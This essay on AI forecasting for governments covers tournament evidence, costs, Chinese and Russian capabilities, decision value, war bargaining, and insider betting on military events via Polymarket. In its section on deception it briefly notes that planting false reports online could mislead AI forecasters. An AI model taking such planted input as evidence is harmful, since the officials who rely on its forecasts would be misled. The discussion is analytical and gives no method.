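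The largest test began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five research teams recruited people to give probabilities on hundreds of questions about world affairs, most of which resolved within a year. Tetlock helped lead one of them, the Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

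The project gave volunteers about an hour of training, which improved their accuracy by roughly 10%, and put the best of them together in teams. It also gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast toward 0 or 1:

Adjusted forecast = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If ten people each have a different reason to think an event is 70% likely, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them.

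The common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30% is misleading. The figure comes from a 2013 newspaper column. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin point out that it compares the forecasting project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market that the analysts used. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Access to secrets doesn't seem to have helped the analysts much on these questions, but the volunteers weren't clearly better at forecasting.

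Other evidence suggests that intelligence analysts are fairly good forecasters. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence.

None of this research measured whether better forecasts led to better decisions, and agencies have been slow to adopt the methods. The American intelligence agencies' internal prediction market opened in 2010 and closed in 2020. IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested combinations of people and machines. One team found that skilled forecasters did better when they saw a statistical model's predictions than when they saw only historical data. The British government opened an internal forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. A year later, The Economist reported that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and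 several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it.

### How governments might use AI forecasters

The RAND Forecasting Initiative is a public American site that began in 2020 as Foretell, a project at Georgetown University. RAND is a research organization that does a lot of work for the US government. The site's *Forecasted Questions* lists the crowd's current forecasts, such as a 5% chance that at least three states in the Middle East and North Africa would announce a new security agreement by June 2026. Another question is whether China, Russia, the United States or the European Union will announce a certain kind of new sanctions.

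Anthony Vassalo, the initiative's co-director, told TIME in 2025 that his biggest remaining problem was getting good forecasts on all the questions he needed to follow. A forecast from top human forecasters can take days and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and RAND would need months to get a first forecast on every question. Vassalo wanted an AI as good as the crowd, though not necessarily as good as a superforecaster, that could monitor hundreds of questions and flag the ones that deserved his best people's attention.

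That was a demanding standard in 2025, because Metaculus's crowd forecast would have ranked fourth on the site if counted as a single forecaster. The best AI forecasters have improved a lot since then, and cost is no longer much of an obstacle. FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold cost $8. At that price, a government could update its forecasts on 500 questions every week for a year for $208,000. Human forecasts at $10,000 each would cost $5 million for the first round alone.

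An AI forecaster could therefore help a government without being better than its analysts, mainly by covering questions they don't follow. For example, if nobody in a ministry is following a small country's coalition talks, a decent forecast that suddenly rises from 5% to 25% is useful.

Vassalo was describing what he needed, so his remarks don't show that American agencies rely on AI forecasters. An agency that did would have little reason to announce it. The best public tests are relevant to these agencies' work, since the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench includes questions from RAND's site and data on armed conflict. *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?* ("How many refugees are coming, where will there be war?"; Bedő, 2026) suggests that AI may now be better than Polymarket's bettors at this kind of question. But on ForecastBench's market questions overall, most AI systems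 were still less accurate than the market.

The forecasts governments need most may also be the least reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

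Rare disasters are even harder, because nobody can easily tell a good forecast from a bad one. Suppose one system gives nuclear war a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. After 50 years without a war, the second system would look only slightly better, because it gave that outcome a 95% chance and the first gave it 61%. Governments still ask such questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) collected forecasts from Metaculus's Pro Forecasters on nuclear use, tensions between the United States and China, and the use of AI in nuclear systems.

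### Could Russia and China build them?

Russia, China or another rival could almost certainly gain from better forecasting systems. A useful scaffold can be simple. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* describes an early bot that had no special training and just followed a carefully written prompt to find news articles and write a report. Other researchers disputed that its forecasting was superhuman, but it did produce forecasts within seconds. Flahavan built a forecasting app over Christmas. If the reported cost of the Cup's winning bot is right, any government could easily afford even a very good scaffold.

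The underlying model is harder to build, but a government can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and are usually some months behind the best American models. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind only Claude Opus 5.5 in one comparison in October, though American companies have released stronger models since.

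A delay of a few months matters less in forecasting than in many other uses of AI. At the 0.9 points a month that Alexander estimated, a Chinese model six months behind would trail by 5.4 points, about the difference between forecasting 60% and 57%. A better scaffold, which was worth 5 to 11 points in fall 2025, might make up for that.

Chinese models already make forecasts in the West. Metaculus ran eleven of its own bots on DeepSeek-R1 this spring, and GLM-4.7, which lost the least money in Zhang and colleagues' Kalshi trial, is also Chinese. These examples are evidence that Chinese models can compete, but they don't show that the models forecast well.

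American officials say that Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that one unnamed American official called this the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

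Stopping distillation would slow Chinese models in general, but it would not keep China from training a good forecaster. A developer can ask a model thousands of questions about future events, wait for the events to resolve, and reward the model for accurate probabilities based on what happened. The startup LightningRod trained one of its models on 100,000 forecasting questions. A rival government could also buy forecasts from an American company through a front company.

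Direct evidence of Chinese government work on AI forecasting predates ChatGPT. In 2018, the South China Morning Post reported that China's foreign ministry was using an early AI system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed to assess political risks and predict events abroad. In 2024, the newspaper described an experiment in which researchers at a Chinese military university gave commercial language models information about the forces in Libya in 2011 and asked what the American military would do next. The models reportedly answered correctly, but their training data almost certainly included accounts of the 2011 campaign, so they may have reproduced those accounts rather than made a forecast.

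The clearest Russian example is Vepr ("wild boar"), a domestic system described in documents that leaked from a state agency and that journalists reported on in 2023. Its purpose is to predict which online discussions could become a threat to the authorities. This is a form of political forecasting, but a system that predicts how a rumor will spread may be useless for predicting an election abroad.

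Chinese companies promote forecasting more openly when the subject is football. 张 (2026), in *Les prédictions de la Coupe du Monde deviennent un nouveau champ*, reports that Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax all offered predictions for the 2026 World Cup, and that the tournament also exposed the limits of such predictions. These Chinese and Russian examples show that both governments are interested in forecasting, but none comes with a public record of scored forecasts on politics or war, so they don't show how good the systems are.

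### What a lead would be worth

Suppose a European country has imposed sanctions on China, and China is considering restricting exports of a mineral until the country drops them. Ending the sanctions would be worth $1 billion to China. If China restricts exports and the country still refuses, China loses $500 million in sales. If China does nothing, there is a 10% chance that the country will drop the sanctions anyway, so doing nothing is worth $100 million on average.

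If p is the chance that the country gives in to the restriction:

Expected result of restricting exports = $1 billion × p − $500 million × (1 − p)

This equals $100 million when p is 40%, so China should restrict exports only if p is higher than that.

| True chance that the country gives in | Expected result of restricting exports | Expected result of doing nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
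| 30% | −$50 million | +$100 million | Do nothing |
| 38% | +$70 million | +$100 million | Do nothing |
| 42% | +$130 million | +$100 million | Restrict exports |
| 60% | +$400 million | +$100 million | Restrict exports |

A small error in the forecast matters only when the decision is close, and then the two choices are worth nearly the same. If Chinese analysts say 42% when the true chance is 38%, China wrongly restricts exports and loses $30 million on average compared with doing nothing. If they say 64% when the true chance is 60%, the error costs nothing, because China should restrict exports either way.

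Across many such decisions, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecaster who is always 4 points too high will cause a wrong choice in 4% of them, at an average cost of $30 million each, or $1.2 million per decision overall. A forecaster who is always 12 points too high will cause three times as many wrong choices, each costing three times as much on average, or $10.8 million per decision overall. The cost per decision grows with the square of the error, like the Brier score.

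A rival would therefore gain almost no advantage from being slightly better at forecasting, but a substantial one from being far better. Such a large lead would require a big improvement beyond the human level, which may not be possible. Alexander's most generous estimate is that AI could pull ahead by roughly twelve points.

The example also makes forecasting look easier to use than it is. China needs two conditional forecasts, one for each choice, and AI systems have been worse at these than at ordinary questions. Past trade disputes are a poor guide, because governments tend to threaten countries that they already expect to give in. China also has to know how much it values each outcome. If ending the sanctions is worth $700 million instead of $1 billion, the break-even chance rises from 40% to 47.5%, a bigger change than most improvements in forecasting would make to its estimate of that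 chance.

### Secrets, tricks and stubborn leaders

A government's forecasts depend on its information as well as its reasoning. Metaculus users correctly predicted the date of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine two weeks in advance, according to TIME. But American intelligence agencies had discovered Russia's plans months earlier, and the Washington Post reported in December 2021 that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. A country with good intelligence and an ordinary AI could often forecast better than one with an excellent AI and only public information.

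An intelligence agency would not want to send secret reports to a commercial AI company, but it can analyze them with an open-weight model on its own computers. This is one reason the models China publishes are useful to governments everywhere.

Russia and China may get more out of public information than Western countries do, because Western countries publish polls, budgets and parliamentary debates, and their politicians argue in front of reporters. A system that reads all of this could probably forecast a vote on sanctions fairly well. In Moscow and Beijing, a few people often make decisions in private, so an equally good Western system would have less information to use. This seems a better reason to worry about rivals' AI forecasters than the possibility that they will have better software.

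Governments also deceive each other. Before Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973, its army had carried out so many exercises that Israeli analysts mistook the final mobilization for another one. Any forecaster, human or AI, that relies on how often mobilizations have led to war is easy to fool this way. Planting false reports online to mislead AI systems would be a cheaper way to deceive them.

An opponent with its own forecaster is even harder to predict. Suppose an army can cross a river at a northern or a southern bridge, and the defenders can guard only one. If the defenders' AI predicts a 70% chance of a northern crossing, they will guard that bridge. But if the attackers' AI predicts this, the attackers will go south. When both sides can anticipate each other, the attackers do best to choose at random, and no forecaster can expect to be right more than half the time. *A framework of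 prediction technologies* suggests that models of such interactions may work only in narrow settings where the relationship between the players is fairly stable. Better AI would help more with events that nobody is trying to hide, such as a harvest or a foreign election.

Even a good forecast may not persuade the people who receive it. The French government had American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, but General Thierry Burkhard, then head of France's armed forces, later said French analysts had thought an invasion would be too costly for Russia. Russia invaded anyway, and the war did prove costly. Nathan Manzotti, who has worked on AI for the US Department of Defense and other agencies, told TIME that many leaders "will throw the data out the window" if it contradicts their gut feeling.

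Authoritarian leaders may be especially hard to advise, because an official who brings an unwelcome forecast risks his career even if a computer produced it. Leaders could also make the opposite mistake of trusting a machine's answer too much, a tendency called automation bias that the Center for AI Safety warns about. A precise figure such as 83% can make a forecast seem more certain than the evidence justifies.

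### Could better forecasts prevent wars?

Some wars begin because both sides expect to win, and a forecast they both trusted could prevent such wars. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic in 1995. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won. One country thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects a war to be worth 70 − 10 = 60. The other thinks it has a 60% chance, so it expects 50. Their estimates can't both be right. But while they believe them, no division of the territory will give both countries as much as they expect from fighting, because those expectations add up to 110 and the territory is worth only 100.

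Now suppose both accept a forecast that gives the first country a 55% chance of winning. The first country then expects 45 from a war, and the other expects 35. Any deal that gives the first country between 45 and 65 is better for both than fighting.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its planners expected Kyiv to fall within days. If the Kremlin had had a better forecasting system, and had believed it, Russia might not have invaded, which would have left Ukraine and its allies much better off.

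A bad forecasting system can also create fear. In the early 1980s, the KGB ran an operation called RYAN to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack, and told its agents to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government offices. A declassified American report from 1990 describes a Soviet computer model that was supposed to warn the leadership when the United States might be tempted to strike. It rated Soviet strength against an American score of 100, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. But officials fed the model reports from agents who knew what Moscow expected to hear.

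Better forecasts would not prevent every war. Fearon also pointed out that countries may fight because they don't trust each other to keep a deal, and an accurate forecast can't solve that. A forecast might even encourage an attack if it correctly predicts that the victim would collapse quickly and nobody would help. Two governments are unlikely to accept the same forecast if each suspects the other of influencing it. A neutral organization could publish forecasts from several systems, including Chinese and American ones, which would at least make it harder to dismiss them all as propaganda.

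### Bets that give away military plans

A rival could learn of a planned attack without forecasting it, by watching for bets from people who know about it. On Polymarket's international exchange, the traders are anonymous but every trade is public. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 large bets on unlikely outcomes, made from 12,355 accounts. *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026) explains how the group looked for insiders by picking out 556 accounts, which it called "orcas". Typically, these accounts won a large bet on an obscure question soon after opening, and many then cashed out and disappeared. The 152 that had bet on military events made a total of $8 million and won 97.2% of the time on average.

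The 97.2% figure is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it sounds, because accounts are classed as orcas partly because they win. If a thousand people each opened an account and made one fair bet at 20 cents, about 200 would win and have perfect records. The group acknowledges that some orcas may have been lucky.

The success rate of all large long-shot bets on war is better evidence, because it includes the losing bets. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) puts it at 52%, though the bets cost 35 cents per contract or less. If insiders always won and everyone else won 35% of the time, insiders would have made about a quarter of the bets. If everyone else won only 20% of the time, as an average price of 20 cents would imply, the insiders' share would be 40%.

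Both estimates are probably too high. When other traders copy an insider, a single leak can produce many winning bets. Skilled forecasters, including AI systems, also look for unlikely events that the market has underpriced, and a run of such bets can look like inside knowledge. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) gives an example from November. The New York Times had questioned a trader's winning bets on Senate races, but the trader's wider history suggested other explanations.

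In April 2026, prosecutors charged an American soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. He allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000, according to *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026). That implies an average price of about 8 cents, so traders thought Maduro's removal very unlikely. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) also links to reports of a case in Israel.

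### Does AI make the leaks easier to use?

Traders already act on these signals. Gillison reports that an orca bet on American military action in Iran hours before the strikes of June 2025. A bot then copied the bet with $200,000, and a large trader bet another $100,000. Something similar seems to have happened before American and Israeli air strikes on Tehran in February 2026. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, said it would be "naive" to think that foreign intelligence agencies weren't watching.

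Watching the markets takes very little AI, since a simple program can flag within an hour every new account that bets at least $2,500 on an unlikely attack. Deciding which alarms to believe is harder. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective studied markets that had already settled, so it knew which accounts had won, but an intelligence agency watching live has to judge a bet before the outcome is known. If 52% of large long-shot bets on war succeed, an alarm based on them will be wrong nearly half the time.

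A warning that is right half the time could still be useful. It might justify moving aircraft or getting commanders out of their headquarters, though not starting a war. These measures take fairly little effort, and a few hours' notice would be enough for some of them.

AI could help separate real alarms from false ones. A language model can work out which obscure contracts would pay off if a particular operation went ahead, and compare an unusual bet with flight records, ship movements and local news. It might also detect people who build up their positions gradually, as Van Dyke did, which is why he was not among the 152 military orcas. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well an AI can do this before the event.

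An AI forecaster could also pick up a leak without looking for insiders. When copycats bet hundreds of thousands of dollars, the price rises, and many AI forecasters consult prices as part of their research. A government that asks its system about the chance of a strike may get an answer that already reflects an insider's bet. But as more AI forecasters trade in these markets, there will be more large bets for innocent reasons, and insiders will be harder to spot. A military could add to the confusion by placing a few false bets of its own for only a few thousand dollars each.

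Official responses have focused on catching insiders. Polymarket says it watches for suspicious trading and has referred dozens of accounts to the authorities, including the one in the Maduro case. By August the CFTC had brought charges in at least three cases of misconduct on prediction markets. The Department of Defense declined to comment on the orcas.

Prosecution may deter some people, but it comes after the secret is out. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective wants exchanges to verify every trader's identity and withhold suspicious winnings until investigators have looked at them, and it wants the riskiest markets banned. A ban would be the most effective of these measures, because a soldier can't reveal an attack by betting on it if nobody offers the bet. The public would also lose a forecast that might warn civilians of an attack, though when a leak raises the price, the target's army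 gets the same warning.

The CFTC's new rule on war contracts may not help much, because it applies to exchanges registered in the United States, and the bets in the study were on Polymarket's international exchange. The US military can forbid its own people to bet there, but it also relies on allies who know its plans to be discreet.
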